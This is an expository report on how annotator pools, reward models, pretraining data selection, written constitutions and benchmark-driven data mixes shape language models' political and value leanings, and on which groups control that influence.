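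The researchers strongly influenced these judgements. They wrote the instructions, answered contractors' queries in a shared chat room, and preferred contractors who agreed with them at least 75% of the time on test questions. They told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data, but to reverse this order for the final evaluation. They acknowledge that they were training the model on their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

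At least one instruction to contractors may have visibly affected the model. InstructGPT's researchers had told them to reward humility about what one knows, and the model sometimes hedged on simple questions with fairly clear answers. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to favour hedging.

Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide independent evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Coyne puts InstructGPT in the first category. In 2022, Anthropic instead let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as evidence.

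In practice, developers often mix these roles. OpenAI's contractors had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that this instruction doesn't specify whether they should apply company policy, their own judgement or the standards of their community, so different people will probably interpret it differently. A company could also describe its model's values as the annotators' choice even if it had selected and instructed them to agree with it.

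### Recent pools and vendors

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) searched the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most of the detail it found about annotators dates from 2022 and 2023. The annotators for Anthropic's 2022 work all lived in the United States, and 68% were White. Meta reported collecting 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, but did not say how many people made them or who they were.

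Some of the early preference data came from online communities, and Reddit's voters were in effect unpaid annotators for both Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Meta began training Llama 2's reward models on several datasets, including Stanford's dataset of Reddit votes.

The more recent documents contain much less about annotators. In its May 2025 documentation for Claude 4, Anthropic mentions "data work platforms" whose workers choose between model outputs, among other tasks. Meta mentions human-generated data from vendors in its documentation for Llama 4. Chalkidis found nothing on the backgrounds of the people involved in recent projects, and nothing in the GPT-5 documentation on whether or how OpenAI used human comparisons. Journalists have reported that workers in lower-income countries do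 much of this work.

Academic projects publish more about their annotators. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collects judgements on how AI agents handle private information, recruited people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. They needed a degree, fluent English and an approval rate of at least 99% on earlier work, and were paid £10 an hour. Each person could judge only six items, so nobody could dominate the data as WebGPT's top five did. The researchers showed annotators an AI-written comparison of the two answers only after they had recorded a first judgement, so that the comparison wouldn't influence it. This pool is more varied than OpenAI's 40 contractors, but it still excludes people without a degree.

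### Does it matter who the annotators are?

Annotators' beliefs matter a good deal when they judge whether language is offensive. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people.

| Annotator's belief or politics | Correlation with rating those five posts as racist |
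|---|---|
| Thinks hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
| Conservative | −0.44 |
| Values the freedom to say offensive things | −0.47 |
| Scores high on a scale of racist beliefs | −0.57 |

*From Sap and colleagues.*

By comparison, the annotators' race had little effect. Black annotators rated the posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated them. A company could therefore balance its annotators by race and still get quite different labels depending on what they believe.

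In a second study, closer to ordinary data collection, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post. People with more racist beliefs again gave the prejudiced posts lower ratings, but political leaning was no longer significantly associated with the ratings. Sap and colleagues asked for personal opinions and gave no definition of racism or offensiveness, so a company with a strict rulebook would probably see less variation.

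Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings with the scores of Perspective API, a widely used program for detecting toxic text. Its scores for the prejudiced posts were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs. This doesn't show that the people who labelled its training data held those beliefs, because the program may have missed prejudice expressed without swearing.

A newer study, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), found much more agreement. Its 550 participants, mostly in the United States and Britain, chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios, with ten people judging each scenario. People of different nationalities, ages and genders chose actions showing a particular trait at similar rates. This is evidence against the choice of annotators having a strong effect, at least for ordinary conduct. It doesn't contradict Sap and colleagues,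 because this study compared demographic groups, while the largest differences in theirs were between people with different beliefs.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) lets researchers study how the choice of annotators affects a model's answers to contested questions. Its 1,500 participants, who include samples matched to the British and American censuses, had 8,011 conversations with language models, many about controversial subjects, and scored 68,371 responses. The dataset links each score to a profile of the person who gave it, so a researcher can train a reward model on one group's scores and check how well it predicts another's.

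Even a varied pool of annotators may not be enough. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the study with 3,603 annotators in five countries, includes experiments in which standard ways of collecting preferences failed to teach a model certain preferences. This is partly because annotators can choose only between the answers they see. If both answers blame rainfall for the flood, annotators who blame the wall can't express that view, however many of them there are.

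### Whose opinions the models matched

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with the American public before and after feedback training. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, gave them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and recorded the probability that each model gave to each option. They then measured how closely these probabilities matched the answers of 60 groups of Americans:

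match = 1 − distance ÷ (number of options − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" and the model always picks the next option on a four-point scale, the distance is 1 and the match is 0.67.

| Group | davinci (no feedback training) | text-davinci-003 (with feedback training) |
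|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

*Match between two OpenAI models and groups of Americans, from Santurkar and colleagues.*

The model without feedback training matched liberals and conservatives about equally well. The one with feedback training was closest to liberals, but it matched every group less well than the first model did, probably because it gave nearly all its probability to a single option, while people within every group disagree. For instance, it expressed approval of Joe Biden with more than 99% probability. We would expect this if feedback training turns majorities into near-certainties, as in the flood example.

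AI21's models changed less. Its model without feedback training matched very conservative people better than very liberal ones (0.805 to 0.780), and after feedback training the two scores were about equal.

We can't conclude that OpenAI's annotators were liberal and passed on their politics. Nobody gave them the Pew questions, and most of those who answered the survey for InstructGPT weren't American. The example answers, the developer's instructions or a slant in other post-training data could also have caused the shift. The companies hadn't published enough to confirm that the models compared differed only in their feedback training.

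The newer models that Elbouanani and colleagues tested lean the same way, but they were finished models, so the result doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of pretraining.

### Reward models are not a blank slate

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Christian and colleagues investigated whether the reward model keeps the language model's values. They had noticed a difference between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. When the two scored one-word answers to a question asking for the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest rewards to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom".

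The researchers tested ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 prompts asking for the best or worst thing in the world. They had the models score single words as answers, then grouped the words using lists that psychologists had compiled. These included a list for agency (words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills") and one for communion (words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

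Compared with the Gemma reward models, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the "worst thing" prompts, as it should if the rankings reflect values. The difference was of medium size. Even the Llama models' ten highest-ranked words included more about communion (3.7 on average) than about agency (2.3). The Gemma models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

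Christian and colleagues found similar differences on other moral dimensions, though these are less convincing. The Llama reward models ranked words about authority higher both when the question asked for the best thing and when it asked for the worst, so they may just favour those words whatever the question.

To find where the difference came from, the researchers then examined small Llama and Gemma models that had only been pretrained, and found the same pattern in their word probabilities. They also compared finished Llama and Gemma models of many sizes, treating the difference between two models' probabilities as the reward that would turn one into the other. In all 21 pairings, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

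Finally, they trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both, to see whether enough preference data would remove the difference.

| Preference data | What happened to the gap |
|---|---|
| 77,000 comparisons (Skywork) | Llama and Gemma moved closer for about the first third of training, then stopped with a gap remaining |
| 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons (Unified Feedback) | More data narrowed the gap; overcoming it seemed to take about 100,000 comparisons or more |
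| The same datasets, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B added | Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap from Llama remained even with 106,000 comparisons |
| More than 630,000 comparisons (reward models from another team) | A large gap between Llama and Gemma remained |

*From Christian and colleagues.*

The other team used a method that deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities, so the last row doesn't show that data stops helping. Large developers can also collect far more data than Christian and colleagues used, as Meta did for Llama 2. But these experiments tested only two dimensions of value, and a developer would need enough comparisons to cover all the others. Most preference data probably has little to do with love or freedom, so it would do little to change how a reward model ranks them.

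This is good evidence that annotators don't simply overwrite what a model learned earlier. The reward models in the training experiment started from versions of Llama and Gemma that their developers had already post-trained, but the matching pattern in the pretrained models suggests that the difference began before that. It isn't clear which text caused it, because the experiments don't connect "Love" or "Freedom" to Wikipedia, Reddit or any other source that the builders might have repeated in the training data. One-word answers are also very different from ordinary conversation, although the researchers cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers.

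Pretraining can therefore affect an assistant twice during feedback training, through the rewards and through the old probabilities that the rewards multiply. With a β of 0.1, the rainfall answer ended at 98% or 94% depending only on its starting probability.

### Judges that follow a written document

Many developers now have a language model compare the answers. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles (the constitution), and a model judges answers against them. The model's choices replace at least some of the annotators' choices. According to Coyne, early studies found that feedback from AI models works about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and costs much less.

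Anthropic describes the principles as "explicit values", in contrast to values a model absorbs implicitly from human feedback. Some draw on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and others encourage the model to consider non-Western perspectives. Other companies have moved in a similar direction. Meta says models generated most of the post-training data for Llama 3, and OpenAI reports training GPT-5 to follow its safety policies.

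Coyne explains that an instruction to human annotators such as "avoid harmfulness" is so vague that it conveys almost none of the designers' preferences, and the annotators have to decide what it means. A constitution is more specific, so it conveys more of its authors' preferences. The judge, rather than the annotators, then fills in what remains, using the word meanings it learned from its training text.

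Suppose the document tells the judge to prefer answers that follow the findings of official inquiries, and an inquiry blamed the town's flood on rainfall. The judge might then choose the rainfall answer in all 100 comparisons, where human annotators had split 60 to 40, and the reward model's training data would not show that anyone disagreed. If the rule instead favoured answers that include credible criticism of public bodies, the judge might choose the answer blaming the wall every time.

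A judge model that follows written principles still has to decide which criticism is credible, and it may have learned how to do that from the encyclopedias, newspapers and forums in its pretraining data. Replacing annotators with such a model could therefore give those sources a second way to influence the assistant. Christian and colleagues' results make this plausible, although they studied reward models, not judges of this kind.

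Some direct evidence suggests that the wording of the document matters. In a 2024 experiment that Chalkidis describes, researchers trained one model on principles chosen by about 1,000 American adults and another on Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on many measures and was more responsive on contentious topics.

Annotators can also influence the document. In a variation called Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model reads people's comparisons and extracts principles that seem to explain them. The annotators' preferences would then reach the assistant as written rules, which a developer could read and edit before using them.

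## Would models hold the same views without the extra weight?

Models would probably still lean left on most political questionnaires if builders gave Wikipedia and Reddit no extra weight. A large web collection that excludes both sites leans left about as much as collections that include them. This is evidence against the idea that these communities cause the lean that models share, though they could still have smaller effects on particular issues.

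### Measuring the politics of training data

Most of this evidence comes from Ceron and colleagues, who chose three families of open models because their training data overlap as little as possible. The models were Olmo 3, Falcon2-11B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and EleutherAI's Pythia-12B. The researchers randomly sampled about 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining mix, and about 200,000 from most of the other collections, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text.

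Two language models then labelled each document as left, right or neutral, with "neutral" covering both balanced and non-political text. On 2,923 news articles that human annotators had rated, this method identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. About four in five of its left or right labels were correct. It did better on 145 political documents from Olmo's training data, identifying 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones.

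| Collection | Stage | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3 post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
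| Better and worse answers | Olmo 3 post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

*From Ceron and colleagues.*

The real ratios could be higher, because the method misses more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. But it also gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. About 95% of a web collection is neutral, so even a much lower rate of such errors could account for a large share of the documents counted as left or right. The margins of error cover only sampling error, so the ratios are less certain than those margins suggest.

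As a second check, the researchers looked at which news outlets the documents came from. Of the documents from outlets with a known lean, between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning outlets. This adds little evidence, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) lean left.

### More selection, but not more slant

Dolmino 3 leans the least of all six collections, even though it is more selected than Dolma 3 and includes the rewritten Wikipedia and Reddit text. If trusted sources produced the lean, we would expect a more selected collection to lean further.

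The difference from Dolma 3 is small and may not mean much. The same researchers' counts for the previous generation, Olmo 2, show the opposite order, with a ratio of about 3.1 for the mid-training collection and 2.8 for the pretraining one. Selecting text more carefully doesn't seem to move its politics in any consistent direction.

Ceron and colleagues also measured stances on eight policy issues. Another language model judged whether each document supported or opposed a policy, and they calculated:

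stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, a stance of 0.59. On test documents, the judge's decisions had an average precision of 78% and a recall of 84%. All six collections leaned the same way on every issue. The stances of the four collections used before post-training had an average pairwise correlation of 0.96.

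### A web collection without Wikipedia or Reddit

RefinedWeb is the most useful collection for this question. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) lists specific websites that the builders excluded, including wikipedia.org and reddit.com. The builders wanted to show that ordinary web pages alone can train a good model, which would be less impressive if most of the pages came from well-known good sources. They also expected others to combine RefinedWeb with those sources and wanted to avoid duplicates.

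The RefinedWeb team also avoided using a quality classifier because they worried it would introduce biases. Instead, they removed bad pages with simple rules about things like length and repetition. The dataset contains no pages from Wikipedia's or Reddit's own sites, and no filter favoured pages resembling them.

The collection that relies less on favoured sources still has 2.27 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Dolma 3 has 1.77, even though it includes some encyclopedia text and its quality classifier learned partly from Reddit answers. If favoured sources were the main cause of the lean, Dolma 3 should have the higher ratio. But the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the collections also differ in when their builders gathered the pages and how they filtered them.

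The Pile includes Wikipedia and two collections selected with the help of Reddit's votes. It has the highest ratio of the pretraining collections, which fits the claim. But its stances on the eight issues are almost the same as those of RefinedWeb, whose team treated trusted sources in nearly the opposite way. The correlation between the two is 0.997, the highest of any pair.

None of this tests the effect of repetition, however. Ceron and colleagues sampled a version of The Pile with duplicates removed, which should also have removed the extra copies of Wikipedia. Olmo 3's pretraining gives encyclopedias almost no extra weight. The comparison is therefore between collections with and without trusted sources, not between reading those sources three times and reading them once.

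The Falcon2 model is also a poor example of training without these sources. Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) report in *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* that Reddit made up 6.1% of the data in the first and longest stage of training, and that they also used encyclopedias and books. An earlier generation of Falcon models comes closer. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a mix with 84% web pages and no repetition of the chosen sources. Two small models, with 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion parameters, come closer still, because RefinedWeb's builders trained them on RefinedWeb alone. Both have been released, so asking them about the eight issues would be an easy next step, if they give usable answers.

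### What still fits the claim

Blocking wikipedia.org doesn't remove Wikipedia's influence from the web. Other sites copy its articles, and RefinedWeb's builders kept one page from each group of near-duplicates, so a copy could survive after they had blocked the original. Journalists and bloggers also use Wikipedia. If the local newspaper takes its account of the flood from Wikipedia, a model can learn to blame the rainfall without being trained on Wikipedia itself.

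Wikipedia's editors would influence the model this way no matter how many passes the builders gave to Wikipedia itself, so this isn't the influence the hypothesis describes.

The stances also vary in strength. Support for an open foreign policy and opposition to free-market economics are about twice as strong in Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 as in RefinedWeb and The Pile. So how builders assemble a collection may affect how far it leans on some issues. Trusted sources probably don't explain the difference, because The Pile includes them and RefinedWeb doesn't, yet the two have similar stances. The topics that Olmo 3's quality classifier rates highly, or the dates of the pages, seem more plausible explanations.

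A better defence of the claim is that Wikipedia's influence could hardly show up in these counts. Even with three passes, Wikipedia made up only 1.5% of The Pile. A source that small can't change a ratio for the whole collection much, but a model might still rely on it heavily for subjects that few other pages cover.

### Could post-training explain the shared lean?

If models get their politics mainly from post-training, the extra weight given to trusted sources in pretraining matters less. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared models from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families before and after post-training, using 89 political statements in 30 versions each. The base models scored around zero on average, while the post-trained models leaned left in all three families.

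Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a similar pattern for attitudes to countries. They described conflicts between two countries to seven pairs of models and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training, but afterwards it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one would expect from where its developer was based. (The title goes further than the evidence, since the study doesn't show whether people or machine-written data caused the change.)

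Post-training data can also give the same base model different views. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of a small Llama model on two popular sets of example answers, WildChat and Alpaca, and asked them about immigration. Training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca left neutral answers almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. Later training on ordinary preference data changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values.

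A base model can score zero because it has no lean or because it answers badly, so these results don't show that pretraining leaves a model neutral. Faulborn and colleagues found that one base model looked left-wing or right-wing depending on how they introduced the statement. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), Llama and OLMo base models gave no usable yes-or-no answers until the prompt included examples. When it did, post-training had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the lean on several. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their base models may have biases that their test didn't bring out.

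There is also some direct evidence that pretraining contributes to these views. Olmo 3's base model leans the same way as the finished versions, but more weakly. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports an experiment that swapped instruction data between models. The models' cognitive biases, or systematic errors in reasoning, depended mostly on which pretrained model was used. These biases aren't political views, but the result is consistent with the finding that reward models keep some of the values of the models they were built from.

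Pretraining most likely gives models a weak lean, which post-training then strengthens. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed how this could happen. They trained base models on answers to survey questions that divide two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans. The share of answers matching one group ranged from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 points. On questions that the training covered, the models favoured the larger side by more than the data did. On other questions, they moved in the same direction, but less. Olmo 3's example answers have more than six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, so this kind of amplification could matter a good deal.

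Liu and colleagues also found that a model can pass its preferences on to another model trained on its outputs, even when none of those outputs answer opinion questions. Developers often train on text from other companies' models. WildChat's answers, for example, came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Preferences could therefore spread between model families that have no web pages in common in their training data.

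### Is the lean a by-product of accuracy?

Another possibility is that training a model to be truthful also makes it lean left. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. The researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes on four sets of facts, covering subjects from science to everyday knowledge. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one from the left and one from the right on the same topic.

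In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got higher average scores, and the gap usually grew with model size. Explicit politics in the facts can't easily explain this, because the researchers found very little and removed it. They also tested whether true statements and left-leaning ones share certain word patterns. That seemed to explain the lean for one set of facts, which language models had written, but not for the other three.

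Some left-leaning statements may just be more accurate. If so, part of the slant researchers measure would be accuracy, and a model could acquire it from any reliable source. But the results by topic don't fit this explanation very well. The reward models trained on facts leaned furthest left on labour unions and furthest right on the death penalty, both largely questions of value. On climate change, where accuracy should matter most, their lean was not clearly different from their lean on the researchers' baseline topic.

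The experiment also doesn't rule out an influence from Wikipedia, which was in Pythia's pretraining data and is the source of one of the four sets of facts. The reward models might have learned to associate truth with Wikipedia's writing style. In addition, GPT-3.5 generated the political statements and may have produced better ones for the left.

Results on model size are mixed. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties on Germany's voting advice website, the Wahl-O-Mat. This would make sense if larger models are more accurate and accuracy produces the lean. But Faulborn and colleagues found that size made little difference among the open models they tested.

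### What do political questionnaires measure?

Much of the evidence for a shared lean comes from questionnaires, which models answer less consistently than people do. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the Political Compass, a questionnaire with no neutral option. When they didn't force the models to choose, all ten often declined to pick an answer, and five picked one for at most one statement. Most studies do force a choice, which seems a poor way to find out what a model would say by default.

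The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and a version of Mistral 7B for the same opinions in ten slightly different ways. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Changing the wording could move either model by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions on the same test. On about a third of the statements, both models mostly agreed when they had to pick an option but mostly disagreed when they wrote a longer piece. Both still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under every wording of the multiple-choice questions.

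Newer work has found similar results. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight models in 14 languages with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the format all strongly affected their positions.

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that training a model on political text did not shift its Political Compass scores any differently from training it on neutral text. A change in scores after training on partisan news or forums may therefore have little to do with the politics of the text. To check, researchers need to train another copy of the model on neutral text and compare the scores.

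Models' political lean on a questionnaire may not carry over to real decisions either. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), 66 models leaned left on a Swiss voting advice questionnaire. But when eight leading models read official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and voted, they agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Some models may also have memorised the results, since the referendums took place between 2021 and 2026 and GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 97.9% of the time.

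Ceron and colleagues avoided some of these problems. They wrote each statement in six forms, combined each form with 12 instructions, and sampled 30 answers per combination, giving 2,160 answers per statement. This averages out the effects of wording, but it still measures agreement with short policy statements. *IssueBench* (2025) is a more realistic alternative. It uses 2.49 million requests for writing help on 212 political issues, based on what real users ask for.

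### Eight issues and one correlation

The correlation of 0.88 between training data and models is an average of seven comparisons, five of which involve versions of Olmo 3. Falcon2's correlation with RefinedWeb was 0.88, with a margin of error from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's correlation with The Pile was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers. The margins are wide because each correlation was calculated from only eight data points, one for each policy issue.

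The eight issues also aren't independent, because people who support more welfare spending tend to support environmental protection too. Suppose a model took the left's side as strongly as possible on all eight issues, for any reason. Based on the researchers' counts for RefinedWeb, its stances would have a correlation of 0.91 with that collection, slightly higher than Falcon2's correlation. A high correlation therefore shows little more than that the data and the model both lean left.

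The correlation also can't identify which collection a model learned from. RefinedWeb and The Pile match so closely that any model that correlates at 0.88 with one must correlate at between about 0.84 and 0.91 with the other. Falcon2 would appear to have learned its politics from The Pile, although it was trained on a different collection. Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as "associative rather than causal".

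### The training run that could settle it

Comparing models with different numbers of passes over Wikipedia could show causation, but a convincing experiment would need some further steps:

1. Pretrain models of the same size on the same number of tokens, with zero, one, three or five passes over Wikipedia, and fill the rest with ordinary web text. Graded steps like those of Liu and colleagues would show whether more weight has more effect.
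2. For the version with no Wikipedia, also remove copies of its articles from other websites.
3. Train a comparison model that makes five passes over other web pages on the same subjects. Otherwise, a change could come from reading more about politics and history, and not from how Wikipedia's editors write about them.
4. Repeat every version with different random seeds.
5. Give all the models the same post-training, and test them before and after it with realistic writing tasks.

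The evidence would support the claim if the models' views shifted steadily as the number of passes increased, shifted further than the comparison model's views, and stayed different after post-training.

Random variation would make this expensive. A common rule of thumb for comparing two averages is:

runs of each version ≈ 16 × (typical variation between seeds ÷ size of the effect)²

Detecting an effect twice as large as the variation between seeds would take about four runs of each version, and detecting one the same size as the variation would take 16. If each run took roughly 20,000 chip-hours, as in the experiment on text about AI systems, testing five versions would take between 400,000 and 1.6 million chip-hours. Smaller models would need far fewer, but they might not respond to the extra passes in the same way.

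*DataComp-LM* trained models to compare classifiers used as quality filters. If those models were kept, asking them about politics might be a very inexpensive way to test whether the filters affect models' views.

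## Who governs a model's outlook as a result?

Nobody governs a model's outlook as a whole. The laboratory has the most control, because its data team decides how much weight each source gets and its staff write the principles the finished assistant should follow. Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's voters influence what the text contains, but not how many times a model trains on it. Several other groups, including the people who write benchmark tests, also have some influence.

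| Decider | What it controls | Whom it answers to | Does it know of its influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's volunteer editors | Wording, sources and what gets a mention | Other editors, and an elected committee for their conduct | Increasingly |
| Reddit's voters | Which links and comments score well | Nobody | Probably seldom |
| Reddit's moderators | Which posts stay up | The company, under its content policy | Probably seldom |
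| Wikimedia Foundation | Servers, bulk access and legal strategy | Its board, and in practice its donors | Yes |
| Reddit, the company | Who may license its posts | Its shareholders | Yes |
| Data vendors | Which annotators a laboratory gets | The laboratories that pay them | Yes, in general terms |
| Benchmark authors | What counts as a better model | Other researchers | Probably seldom |
| The laboratory's data team | Sources, filters and passes | The laboratory's managers | Yes for abilities, less clearly for outlook |
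| Authors of written principles | Rules for the assistant and for AI judges | The laboratory's leaders | Yes |

The last column is partly guesswork, since nobody seems to have surveyed these groups.

Wilmot, who interviewed some of Wikipedia's editors, writes that chatbots' use of their articles is dragging them into the culture war, though they see themselves as loyal to policies and methods more than to any politics. A few, like the animal welfare volunteers, want to influence chatbots. But an editor who is worried about this influence can only improve the article, because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy the text. A correction reaches only the models trained on later copies, and Olmo 3, for example, was trained on a copy dated March 2023.

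Someone who upvoted a news story on Reddit in 2015 could hardly have expected OpenAI to treat that vote as a sign of good writing.

Data vendors find the annotators, but the laboratory usually writes the instructions, so vendors mostly influence who does the judging. The people who write an assistant's principles have the most direct influence on what it says about contested subjects. Their influence is also the easiest to inspect, at least when the company publishes the principles.

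### Benchmark scores as votes on the training mix

Olmo 3's data team didn't decide by hand how much of its web text should be about science, politics or fashion. It used the results of small trial models to search for the best mix, a method that Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe in *Olmix*. The best mix is the one with the lowest predicted average error:

average error = (error on test 1 + error on test 2 + … + error on test n) ÷ n

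In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, n is 52, and the tests cover mathematics, code and commonsense questions. The error measures how poorly a model predicts the text of the right answer. The formula has no term for political views, framing or the balance between sources.

Each test therefore helps determine what the model is trained on. A benchmark with many parts can count many times, because Chen and colleagues count parts such as the different programming languages of a coding test separately. If they added a single test of political balance, it would be one of 53 and make up less than 2% of the total. A training mix could do badly on that test and still be chosen because it did slightly better on algebra.

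The choice of tests has a real effect on the training data. Ettinger and colleagues report that the best mix of web text gave far more weight to science, mathematics, technology and software than those topics have on the web. This mix improved the average score, although results got worse on 13 of 54 tests. When the team changed the tests to emphasise question answering, mathematics or coding, the method produced a different mix for each, favouring the corresponding ability. With tests written by other people, Olmo 3 might have had quite different training data.

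Pages about the flooded town are unlikely to improve a model's algebra or Python. If their topic gets a smaller share of the training data, the model is trained on less of the argument between the council and its critics, even though nobody on the data team has an opinion about the flood wall.

Benchmark authors have limited control over the model, because most of them write tests to measure abilities and the data team chooses which tests to use. Ettinger and colleagues gave priority to science, medicine, mathematics and code, and dropped some tests with noisy results. They also set some proportions directly, such as a 75% share for web text while they were choosing the mix of programming languages. There is no direct evidence that these topic weights changed Olmo 3's outlook. Still, the method lets a team choose trillions of tokens without anyone having to consider how those tokens will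 affect the model's views.

### What licences control

Anyone can reuse Wikipedia's text for free if they give credit and share adaptations under the same licence. So companies that pay the Wikimedia Foundation are mainly buying convenient delivery. The Foundation's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, sells hourly copies of every language edition, the latest version of individual articles, and a live stream of changes. Its *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) names Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners, alongside Google and several smaller companies, but doesn't list OpenAI or Anthropic.

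The Foundation has some leverage because it runs the servers. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation is slowing access for some scrapers, the programs that copy pages in bulk. *Mining the commons*, a scholarly article that argues for a settlement among everyone involved, says that scrapers had become Wikipedia's heaviest users, so small donors were unwittingly subsidising commercial training. It says the Foundation began pursuing licensing deals only after this became unsustainable and Jimmy Wales had publicly urged the companies to pay, in November 2025. But Newsday reports that Google signed up in 2022, so that account can't be quite right.

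None of these contracts is known to give the editors a say in how much weight their text gets in training. A company could buy hourly copies and train on them once, five times or not at all. A laboratory can also train on the text without a contract, as Olmo 3's builders did with a free copy.

Reddit has more power to refuse. Its users own their posts but grant the company a broad licence, and the company sells access. It announced deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024, and Constellation Research's *Wikimedia Enterprise adds more LLM providers* mentions both. In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had scraped the site without permission. The people who wrote, ranked and moderated the posts aren't parties to the deals.

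A court case in New York could change how much licences matter. As Hendrix (2026) explains in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using their work. The main question is whether training on copyrighted text is fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide it without a trial. On November 6 he allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs.

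Wikimedia proposed a brief that supports neither side. According to Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, Wikimedia argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches web pages and builds its answer from them, probably was not. Its lawyers are trying to protect both the use of free text and the incentive to write it. Wright (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*, quotes their objection to treating fair use as "a green light to snub licensing terms".

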